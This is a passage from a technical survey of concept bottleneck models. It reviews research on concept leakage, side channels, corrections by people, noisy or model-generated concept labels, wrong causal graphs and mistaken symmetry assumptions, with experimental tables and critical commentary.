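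Concept layers also kept information that was irrelevant to the task. In pictures of simple shapes in a coloured room, for example, the concept scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about the room's orientation. This kind of leakage score therefore doesn't show that the hidden information changes any answers.

Concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector instead of a single number, rank differently depending on the test. Almudévar and colleagues found more hidden information in them than in ordinary bottleneck models on the robot-arm pictures (43% against 28%) and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 (27% against 19%), but slightly less on two other datasets. Raman and colleagues recommend these models because their scores moved less under the adversarial search (0.72 against 1.00). But on the same artificial pictures, blacking out an unrelated object moved their scores by 0.36,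 seven times as much as the ordinary model's.

Almudévar and colleagues also compared their measure with three that need only the concept labels and scores. The first checks whether the concept layer groups images in the same way as the true concepts do, and its rank correlation with hidden information ranged in strength from 0.71 to 0.95 across the five datasets. The second, the oracle score, checks whether concept scores are more closely related to each other than the true concepts are, and its correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. The third, disentanglement, checks whether each part of the layer captures at most one concept, and its correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.99. Each correlation covers fewer than ten model variants, so these figures support using the first two measures only as rough guides when nobody has labels for the missing attributes.

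### Hard concepts

The most direct remedy is to stop the label predictor from seeing degrees of confidence. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, study "hard" bottlenecks, whose label predictor learns from true yes-or-no values and accepts nothing else. The encoder still produces probabilities, but the model uses them only to average over the possible combinations of concepts:

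p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|c), summed over all combinations c.

In the black-wings example, the label predictor gives each species a 50% probability for either value of the concept, so the average stays at 50% whether the encoder outputs 0.6 or 0.9. The encoder's output therefore no longer leaks information about the species, and the model can only guess.

Hard concepts have a second cost when the encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose an image leaves it undecided between "fur" and "scales", which never occur together. Separate predictions of 0.5 each give a probability of 0.25 to an animal with both and 0.25 to an animal with neither. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

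p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x,c₁) · p(c₃|x,c₁,c₂) · …

If it draws "fur" first, it can rule out "scales", so the two possible animals get 0.5 each. Havasi and colleagues report that this improved concept accuracy and accuracy after corrections, compared with both soft concepts and hard concepts predicted separately.

Limiting concept scores to yes or no stops them from carrying more information than their labels, but the labels can still be meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues split images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random boundaries and treated each boundary as a concept. One hundred of these meaningless yes-or-no values were enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy, and the soft scores for the same concepts reached 92%. They also tested concept whitening, which removes the correlations between concept dimensions, and could still predict each concept from dimensions assigned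 to others, because two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other.

### Minimal bottlenecks

Almudévar and colleagues use the name "minimal concept bottleneck model" for a bottleneck trained with their penalty on surplus information. They tested several penalty strengths alongside the autoregressive design. In the table, "hidden" is the percentage by which the concept layer reduces uncertainty about unlisted, task-relevant attributes, and "correct" is the percentage of answers that are right.

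| Model | Robot arm: hidden | Robot arm: correct | CIFAR-10: hidden | CIFAR-10: correct | Birds: hidden | Birds: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 35.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Autoregressive | 28.2 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 75.5 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
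| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On the robot-arm pictures, the autoregressive model and the strongly penalised one both fell to about 25% correct. Because they restrict information in different ways, 25% is probably close to the best accuracy the listed concepts can support, and most of the ordinary bottleneck's 99.9% came from information outside those concepts. The autoregressive model's "hidden" figure is no lower than the ordinary model's because the researchers measured it before converting the layer's values to yes or no, when the layer still held information that the label predictor doesn't receive.

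The penalty worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version removed less than one percentage point of the hidden information and lowered accuracy by about three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds.

The same researchers simulated corrections on CIFAR-10, the birds and a set of animal photographs. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's errors, as it did in the black-wings example. Corrections helped minimal models with a weak or medium penalty the most, especially while some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal photographs, every model contained little hidden information, and corrections affected them all in nearly the same way.

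### A leakage penalty and a more flexible label predictor

Moreau and colleagues' f-CBM, from March 2026, takes an image and a text, or a text alone, and adds a smooth version of concept-task leakage to its training objective as a penalty. The penalty grows when the model's score for a concept carries either more or less information about the answer than the true concept does. In a test on news articles with photographs, early scores for "athletic performance" differed systematically between stories about technology, music and food, where athletics should hardly matter. Later in training, the three distributions of scores nearly merged.

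The other change is to the label predictor. Suppose one species has bills of medium length. In a linear label predictor, a species' score can rise with bill length or fall with it, but can't peak in the middle, so joint training may distort the "bill length" score until it peaks for that species. f-CBM learns a separate curve for each pairing of a concept with a label and adds up the results, a design called a Kolmogorov–Arnold network layer. People can still plot and inspect each curve. On the news data, switching to this layer halved the concept error and cut task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, with almost no change in accuracy. The leakage penalty cut task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

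On the news task, with the smaller of two base networks, the full f-CBM model was 97.7% accurate, compared with 98.5% without a bottleneck. Its leakage score was 0.005, compared with 0.027 for an independently trained bottleneck and more than 0.37 for two other designs. But that task has only four categories and leaves little room for accuracy to fall. On 15 bird species, with the larger base network, f-CBM was 85.3% accurate, compared with 95.8% without a bottleneck. The independently trained model was only 72.3% accurate, but it leaked less (0.025 against 0.045) and had less than a third of f-CBM's concept error.

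A model trained to minimise concept-task leakage should score low on it. Inter-concept leakage also fell, which is somewhat better evidence because the penalty doesn't target it directly. As a separate check, Moreau and colleagues report simulated corrections for the news data with the smaller base network, in which they replaced predicted concepts with the true values. f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as they replaced more concepts. One of the leakier designs got worse, and the other hardly changed. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly despite its low leakage score, so that score alone doesn't predict how a model will respond to corrections.

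The "true" values in this test came from models, not people. A language model proposed the list of news concepts, and two other models scored each article and photograph by its similarity to the concept names. The corrections therefore made f-CBM's scores match those models' scores, and the test would treat any errors in the models' scores as correct.

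## Experiments with incomplete concept lists and side channels

Suppose an animal classifier has the concepts "four legs", "long tail" and "green skin" but lacks "scales". A lizard and a newt can match on all three, yet only the lizard is a reptile. If half the animals with this profile are reptiles and half are amphibians, someone who knows the three concepts still has one bit of uncertainty, so H(Y|C) = 1. A photograph shows whether the animal has scales and removes that uncertainty, so H(Y|X,C) = 0. The difference is what the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts:

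I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = 1 bit.

A concept list is complete if this quantity is close to zero. Makonnen and colleagues note that concept lists for real problems are often incomplete. Labels are expensive, and Espinosa Zarlenga adds that designers can't foresee every concept a future task will need. Large pretrained models can propose and label concepts automatically, but classifiers built this way still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and that the pretrained model can recognise.

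The bird attributes are complete because the majority vote gave every species its own fixed profile, so researchers delete concepts to study incompleteness. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They also kept 9 of 85 concepts, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce", from a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

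| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Hard bottleneck (yes-or-no concepts only) | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Network without named concepts | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

With a short list, the hard bottleneck lost 22 to 24 percentage points of accuracy, while the concept embedding model, which lets extra information through, lost at most 6. The missing concepts clearly limit accuracy on the animal task, since even the true values of the listed concepts allow only 76.2%. On the birds, the true values of the 22 listed concepts allow 84.9%, far above the hard bottleneck's 47.9%. Most of its errors on that task therefore come from predicting concepts wrongly, and a shorter list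 leaves fewer other concepts to compensate. Extra information can make up for these mistakes as well as for missing concepts.

### Paths around the named concepts

Designers have several ways to let the extra information through:

- A hybrid model places unlabelled units z beside the concept scores, and the label predictor receives both: ŷ = f(ĉ, z).
- A concept embedding model, the design that Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". It mixes them according to the predicted probability p, giving p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻. A correction sets p to 1 or 0 and so selects one vector, which can still carry other details of the image.
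- A residual predictor adds its own score to the one based on concepts: ŷ = h(ĉ) + r(x).

All three have a residual channel, or side channel, that can leave the named concepts unused. The label predictor in a hybrid model can put all its weight on z. In an embedding model, v⁺ and v⁻ can both encode the species, so switching between them doesn't change the prediction. A residual score can be so large that no change to h(ĉ) alters the answer. Still, Madsen and colleagues kept a side channel in their language model because the model was much less capable without it.

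*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model relies on this channel by replacing z with a value that doesn't depend on the image and counting how often the answer stays the same. A score of 100% means the channel never changes an answer.

They tested five designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add. The models trained only for accuracy had low scores. The digit task is more informative because its concepts name both digits and therefore determine the sum. Even models whose label predictor was flexible enough to add the digits used the side channel. A model can therefore rely on a channel added to fill gaps in a concept list even when the concepts are sufficient.

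A simple label predictor may need the side channel even when the concept list is complete. For example, a linear predictor can't compute "exactly one of c₁ and c₂ is true" from the two concepts alone. If one unlabelled unit encodes "c₁ and not c₂" and another encodes "c₂ and not c₁", it can compute this by adding them. The linear layer is still easy to read, but its largest weights are then on the unlabelled units.

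Debot and Marra also penalized models during training for differences between predictions made with and without the channel. In a linear model that judged whether a celebrity was young, the penalty shifted weight from unlabelled units to concepts such as "gray hair", and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. On the digit task, the flexible models succeeded without relying on the channel, while the linear models could be either accurate or independent of the channel, but not both.

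### The case for benign leakage

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The premise is that users won't give up much accuracy for interpretability. If the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model must get the missing information, I(Y;X|C), from somewhere other than the concepts.

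The proposal divides each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the residuals together. Leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual holds all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. In the reptile example, it has to encode whether the animal has scales.
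- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Given the rest of the model's representation, C̄ᵢ adds as much about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the residual also recorded the number of legs, the "four legs" score might add nothing, and correcting it might have no effect.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss computed with every listed concept set to its true value:

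L_int = average of −log P(y | C = c, R).

The residual keeps the value that the encoder computed from the image. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss further only by making the residual more informative. In the reptile example, the loss is one bit if R does not encode the scales and zero if it does. The derivation assumes that corrections change only the concept part of the representation.

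The loss does not require localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training favours simple solutions, and that reading a concept from where corrections put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without a concept loss but set 22 of its internal units to the true concept values when computing L_int. Correcting those units then improved the network's answers. The units had also come to track their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 81%. This supports the hypothesis, though 81% is well below what direct training on concept labels achieves.

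### The experiment with 22 bird concepts

In the main experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga compared a hybrid model, which had 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled units, with an independently trained bottleneck. The hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the bottleneck. Their concept scores were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. With several concepts corrected, the hybrid model was also more accurate than the bottleneck with all 22 corrected.

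Both label predictors were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights. For each species, the hybrid model's five most heavily weighted concepts included on average 4.31 of the bottleneck's top five. Two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the added loss, the hybrid model's overlap with the bottleneck was only 2.01, and correcting its concepts didn't improve its answers. The loss also made several other leaky designs responsive to corrections, including on other datasets. For a dataset with 717 types of scene and about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the residual units at random during training to stop the model from memorising images.

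The overlap shows that the hybrid model ranks the named concepts much as a bottleneck does, but it doesn't measure the combined influence of the 500 unlabelled units. If five concepts each had a weight of 2 and each unlabelled unit had a weight of 0.1, the concepts would fill all five top places, but the unlabelled units could add up to 50 to a species' score, compared with 10 from the concepts. Since the two models' concept scores were about equally accurate, most of the 26-point gain in accuracy probably came through the unlabelled units.

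### Objections and replies

Those units could contain the decisive reason for an answer. A model might give a lizard high scores for "four legs" and "long tail" and classify it as a reptile because its residual has picked up the scales, or because it has picked up the heat lamp in the lizard's tank. The concept scores would be the same either way. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that experts also give partial explanations, and that a model without leakage has the same short list of concepts and makes more mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer the leaky model's answers. But a hard bottleneck's answer depends only on its concept values, so those values fully account for the answer even when it is wrong, which is useful for someone checking whether a model relies on irrelevant cues like the heat lamp.

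Leakage can also make corrections fail on unfamiliar images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) added black and white specks to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary bottleneck with every concept corrected scored 89.3% on both clean and noisy images, because the corrections had replaced everything the label predictor received. A concept embedding model scored 90.6% on clean images but only 75.3% on noisy ones. Its corrections selected the right vectors, but the encoder had computed those vectors from a noisy image.

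Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors shared by all images and adds an image-specific residual to each:

v = v_fixed + (1 − H(p)) · r(x).

The entropy H(p) is 1 bit when the encoder is undecided, so the residual is removed, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99, so 92% of the residual is kept. Training also drops residuals at random so that the model learns to work without them. With nine animal concepts, MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the concept embedding model's. But corrections didn't always bring it back to the accuracy it had on clean images, and people can't correct a concept if noise makes it unrecognisable to them. The entropy rule also depends on the encoder being uncertain about unfamiliar images, so a confident mistake would leave most of the residual in place.

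In the later position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that failures on unfamiliar data and reliance on accidental patterns such as the heat lamp are legitimate concerns, and does not try to refute them. The paper treats reliance on accidental patterns as a problem of neural networks in general, which is fair. But the failed corrections on CIFAR-10 are more specific to leaky designs, since the ordinary bottleneck didn't have them.

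Concept accuracy, response to corrections and weight rankings are only stand-ins for interpretability, which has no agreed definition. Espinosa Zarlenga uses them because critics of leakage do, and concludes that the claim "leakage makes models less interpretable" can't be tested until someone defines interpretability. By the same reasoning, good results on these measures can't show that a leaky model is as interpretable as a bottleneck. Debot and Marra offer a testable criterion, which is how often the model's answer stays the same without the side channel. They warn that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on that channel. Applying their test to the hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units would show how many of its answers depend on those units.

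### True corrections that make answers worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still get worse when people correct it.

Their proof uses a listed concept C and an unlisted factor U, each equal to 0 or 1, and an answer Y = C + bU. The residual stores U in scrambled form, as Z = Ĉ ⊕ U, where ⊕ is exclusive or and Ĉ is the predicted concept. The label predictor recovers U by computing Ĉ ⊕ Z.

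Suppose b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1. If the encoder wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0, then Z = 0 ⊕ 0 = 0, and the model answers 0 + 10 × (0 ⊕ 0) = 0, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1 while Z stays at 0, the model answers 1 + 10 × (1 ⊕ 0) = 11, which is off by 10. The error grows because Z was computed from the wrong concept, so combining it with the corrected one gives the wrong value for U.

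In this construction, localization holds exactly, and the shortfall in sufficiency shrinks towards zero as concept errors become rarer, but increasing b can still make the harm arbitrarily large. The example is artificial, and training with L_int would penalize this label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because their effect also depends on how the label predictor uses the representation.

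L_int also has a practical gap because it tests the model only with every concept corrected, whereas a person might correct three out of fifty. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and followed 512 random orders of correction. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the sequences, the loss at some intermediate point was higher than before any correction. These sequences were more common when the concept list left out more information.

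They then added a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

This reduced the share of sequences with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%. A sequence counts as harmful however small the increase in loss, so the share of harmful sequences measures how common the problem is, not how serious it is. A user of the improved model would still have a roughly even chance of passing through a state slightly worse than the starting point.

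### Passing a correction on to the residual

In the scrambled example, the correction does damage because Z keeps the value it had under the wrong concept. Marcou and colleagues designed their residual stochastic concept bottleneck model to update the residual too. For each image, the model predicts an average score for every concept and every residual unit, along with a table of covariances that describes how the scores vary together. When a person corrects the concepts, the expected residual scores move to

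μᵣ + Σᵣc Σcc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c).

μᵣ and μ_c are the predicted averages for the residual and the concepts, z_c holds the corrected concept scores, Σᵣc contains the covariances between residual units and concepts, and Σcc contains those among the concepts. If a single concept has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a residual unit, raising the concept's score from −1 to 2 raises the unit's expected score by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the covariance is zero, the unit's expected score does not change. The model then turns all the scores into yes-or-no values and passes them to a linear label predictor.

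With 20 residual units and L_int, the new model identified 68.2% of the birds using the short concept list, compared with 49.0% for the same design without a residual and 64.8% for the concept embedding model. With nine animal concepts, the new model reached 91.8%, well above the 76.2% that the true concept values allow, so it must have used information from outside the list. Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. The concept embedding model was slightly more accurate after all 22 corrections, but the new model was more accurate after only a few, which is the more likely situation in practice.

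The added loss, L_int, was essential when the residual was large. Without it, correcting the bird concepts in a model with 500 residual units barely changed accuracy. Adding L_int made corrections about equally effective with 20 or 500 units.

It is less clear how much updating the residual contributes. Marcou and colleagues don't report a version that keeps L_int but holds the residual fixed during corrections, and they caution that the update would have little effect if the covariances were weak. The covariance table also grows with the square of the number of variables, so 22 concepts and 500 residual units need a 522 by 522 table for every image. The residual units still have no names, but the covariances differ from image to image, and Marcou and colleagues suggest that comparing them could help people work out what each unit encodes, perhaps including concepts missing from the list.

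## Experiments in which the supplied concepts, causal graph or symmetry are wrong

A concept list can include everything that matters and still mislead a model. The training labels may be randomly or systematically wrong. The model may learn a concept from pictures unlike those it is later used on, or the list may include a property that has nothing to do with the answer. The causal graphs and symmetries that designers supply can also be wrong. Some of these mistakes lower accuracy, so an ordinary test finds them. Others barely affect accuracy because a trainable part of the model compensates, and they show up only when someone checks or corrects the concepts.

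### Random errors in concept labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each yes-or-no concept label in the bird and animal datasets with a fixed probability before training. They measured accuracy on the answer, accuracy on the concepts, and an alignment score for how well the learned representations match the true concepts. For the birds, they also corrected every concept and measured accuracy again. All figures are percentages.

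| Labels flipped | Birds: answers correct | Birds: concepts correct | Birds: alignment | Birds: answers correct after all corrections | Animals: answers correct | Animals: concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3 | 96.5 | 84.3 | 99.8 | 86.5 | 78.5 |
| 20 | 50.4 | 91.6 | 71.8 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 78.1 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 85.4 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 75.3 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the bird model still got 85% of concepts right but identified almost no species. Most of the errors were in about 23% of the concepts, where accuracy dropped to 39.6%, while accuracy on the rest stayed at 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all in the less accurate group. Errors in the species labels did much less harm than errors in the concept labels.

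Corrections worked well at moderate noise. With 20% of the labels flipped, correcting the ten concepts the model was least certain about raised accuracy from about 50% to 82%, while correcting ten random concepts raised it only to 62%. With 40% flipped, even correcting every concept left the model well below the 74.3% that the clean model reached with no corrections. Since every concept value was then correct, the remaining errors came from the label predictor. For one species of sparrow, the predictor had learned to give very little weight to "grey back" and a lot to irrelevant concepts.

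Random errors do so much harm because the bird dataset has only about 30 training photographs per species, too few for the errors to average out reliably. If a species has black wings and each label for that concept has a 40% chance of being flipped, there is about a 10% chance that most of the 30 labels are wrong. At that rate, each species would have about 11 wrong concepts out of 112. A network can do better than this by pooling species that share a concept, or worse by memorising individual labels.

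Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, also tried a more realistic pattern of errors. The people who labelled the birds had rated their confidence from 1 to 4, so the researchers flipped 10% of the most confident labels and up to 40% of the least confident. In a jointly trained bottleneck, species accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, but average concept AUC fell further, from 93.7% to 87.6%. Joint training did not protect accuracy from every pattern of errors, since flips unrelated to confidence caused large losses on the birds and on photographs of celebrities.

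The proposed remedy draws a concept value at random from the encoder's own predicted probabilities and adjusts the encoder only if that value disagrees with the label, whereas ordinary training adjusts it after every label. If the encoder assigns the recorded label probability p, the average adjustment shrinks from 1 − p to (1 − p)². With the confidence-based errors, this raised species accuracy to 79.3% and concept AUC to 91.3%. Corrections on the birds and celebrities also remained about as effective as with clean labels, except at high rates of noise.

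Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb the training updates less under their method. But the proof compares the absolute size of the disturbance, so halving every update would satisfy the same inequality, even though it would shrink the updates from correct labels equally. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

### Consistent errors in labels made by other models

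Designers who can't afford human labels often get them from a vision-language model, which matches pictures with text. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested such labels on synthetic pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They used two classifiers to turn each layer's concept scores into one of 36 classes. One learned from the scores, so it could compensate for badly learned concepts. The other could not, because it applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. The table gives the results as percentages. Its first three rows use true labels, and the last three use labels from the pretrained vision models CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO.

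| Training data for the concept layer | Concepts correct | Answers correct, trained classifier | Answers correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

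The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, including the last four, where the concept layers were faulty.

Random flips did almost no harm here. The layer trained on them agreed with its training labels 75% of the time, as expected if it had learned the true concept and ignored the flips. In the training data, 75% of striped objects are labelled "striped", as are 25% of the others. A model that learns these averages outputs 0.75 for striped objects and 0.25 for the rest, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates the two groups correctly.

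Suppose a vision-language model labels every picture of water as containing a boat. All the water pictures without boats then have the same wrong label, so the errors don't average out. Training on more of these pictures only makes the encoder predict "boat" more confidently for pictures of water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues express the difference as a condition on the label errors. Let δ(x) be the supplied label minus the true one, and let f(x) be the network's activations. Training on the supplied labels leads to the same concept layer as training on the true ones if

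average of δ(x) · f(x) = 0.

If 30 of 100 pictures show water but no boat, and an activation is 1 for water and 0 otherwise, the average product of error and activation is 0.3, so the condition fails. Strictly, the condition can also fail with random flips. Suppose half the objects are striped and an activation is +1 for stripes and −1 otherwise. With 25% of labels flipped, the average error is −0.25 on striped objects and +0.25 on the others, so the average product is −0.25. This moves the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25, which makes the model less confident but doesn't push any score across the cut-off. In the experiment, the correlations between random errors and individual activations were close to zero.

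The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast with the bird experiment, where flipping 20% of the labels caused a drop of 24 percentage points. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained only a small layer on simple pictures, whereas Park and colleagues trained a much more flexible encoder on few photographs per species. Random errors cancel only if the model has enough examples to average over and doesn't memorise each one.

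Concept accuracy can also be misleading. The layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels got 85% of concepts right, but the fixed rule got only 4% of answers right, barely better than guessing. Grounding DINO rarely detected some of these simple shapes and textures. A model that nearly always predicts "absent" is usually right about a property that most pictures lack, but its predictions don't give the rule the information needed to work out the answer.

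Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking sources of labels by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet it had by far the worst result with the fixed rule. The correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are, so it isn't enough on its own to rank the sources.

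### Concepts learned from different pictures

A concept layer trained on perfect labels can still be inaccurate if its training pictures differ from those in the task. In the third row of the table, the layer learned concepts such as "striped" from abstract patterns. It was 98% accurate on such patterns but only 77% on the task pictures.

Another training set, with several objects in each picture, gave almost the opposite result. Only 70% of concepts were correct on the task, but the fixed rule got 99% of answers right. The directions the layer used to detect concepts nearly matched the true ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 would be identical). A misplaced cut-off between "present" and "absent" could explain these results, since it would lower concept accuracy while keeping the objects in the right order.

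A bound from earlier work on changing data sources relates the two errors:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept data + d/2 + smaller terms.

The quantity d measures how different the two sets of pictures are. To estimate it, Schmalwasser and colleagues train another classifier to tell the sets apart. If that classifier's error rate is ε, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), which ranges from 0 when the sets are indistinguishable (ε = 0.5) to 2 when the classifier never errs. At d = 2 the bound allows an error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The estimate is more useful for comparing possible training sets. Across pairs of the four sets, its correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9, and calculating it requires no concept labels from the task. The method assumes that a concept means the same thing in both sets.

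### A wrong causal graph

An ordinary bottleneck treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer. If a doctor corrects "smoker", the model's estimate of "bronchitis" stays the same. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts in a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, so that a correction can spread. The model computes each concept, apart from those with no causes in the graph, as a weighted sum of its direct causes:

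Vᵢ = Σ θᵢⱼ(x) · Vⱼ, summed over the direct causes j of i.

A separate network computes the weights θ afresh for every input x.

The researchers then damaged the graph by reversing, adding or removing between 5% and 100% of its arrows. They used five datasets generated from known graphs, on subjects such as lung disease and car insurance. Accuracy on the answer hardly changed. On lung disease it was 71.8% with 5% of the arrows altered and 70.2% with all of them altered, and on car insurance it was 67.2% in both cases.

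De Felice and colleagues describe this as robustness and offer a proof that the model can approximate any answer whatever the graph. The changing weights make this possible. If the right output is 0.9 and the only direct cause has the value 0.5, the separate network can set the weight to 1.8. If that cause is replaced with an unrelated concept whose value is 0.3, the network can set the weight to 3 and get the same output. The weights therefore act much like a side channel, and accuracy is almost no evidence that the graph is right. The tests with damaged graphs didn't measure concept accuracy or the effect of corrections.

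Other experiments in the same work suggest that the graph does matter for corrections. One used coloured digits, with the concepts "number" and "colour", and asked whether each digit was odd or even. During training, every odd digit was green and no even digit was, so colour predicted the answer perfectly despite being irrelevant to the question. The test reversed this pattern. An automatic search of the data drew an arrow between colour and the answer, and a language model then removed it. All the models did badly on the reversed colours. When the researchers supplied the correct number, the model without the colour arrow reached about 90%, and ordinary bottlenecks improved less. The missing arrow may not account for the whole gap, because the models also differ in other ways.

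Another experiment applied an invented hiring rule to photographs of celebrities. A candidate counts as "qualified" if they are attractive, or if they wear both heavy make-up and lipstick, and the employer hires qualified candidates with pointy noses. Attractiveness should therefore have no effect on hiring once the value of "qualified" is fixed. Fixing it reduced the effect to exactly zero in the model with the causal graph, but raised it from 12.3% to 21.9% in an ordinary linear bottleneck. However, the zero follows from the graph, which contains no other path from attractiveness to hiring. If the employer also favoured attractive people directly and the designer had left out that arrow, the effect in the model would still be zero.

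*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) presents a method for dividing the credit for a prediction among its inputs along the paths of a causal graph. The experiments corrupted 25%, 50% or 75% of the graph's arrows and compared the resulting explanations with known causes. Removing or reversing true arrows made the explanations substantially worse, while adding false ones barely affected them. This is probably because a model fitted to the altered graph can give an unnecessary input almost no weight, but can't use an input that the graph has cut off.

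De Felice and colleagues take the opposite view of the risk. When they score a graph, they treat an added arrow as four times as serious as a missing one, because it can let an accidental correlation into the model. The two views are compatible, because a false arrow does little harm if the data contain no correlation between the variables it connects. In the coloured digits, that correlation was perfect, so fitting the data would strengthen the false arrow instead of suppressing it.

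### A symmetry that the task lacks

A model that has to give the same answer when a picture is upside down can't tell a 6 from a 9. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, work out what such a mistake costs. For a given input and a transformation such as a half turn, the symmetry built into the model can be:

- correct, if the turned input also occurs in the data and has the answer the symmetry predicts, as with a printed 0 or 8;
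- incorrect, if the turned input occurs but has a different answer, as with 6 and 9;
- extrinsic, if the turned input never occurs, as with an upside-down 4.

An orbit is a set of inputs that the transformations turn into one another. An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same answer, so at best it can choose the most common one. Its error rate therefore satisfies

error ≥ Σ min over y of P(the input is in the orbit and its true answer is not y),

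summed over all orbits. For continuous data, the sum becomes an integral.

Suppose that all ten digits are equally common and that every 6, turned upside down, is an equally likely 9. The 6s and 9s together make up 20% of the data. A rotation-invariant classifier can get only half of them right, so its error is at least 10%. If 6s made up 8% of the data and 9s 12%, it would do best to answer "9" for both, and its error would be at least 8%. These minimums don't depend on the number of training examples, so more data can't lower them.

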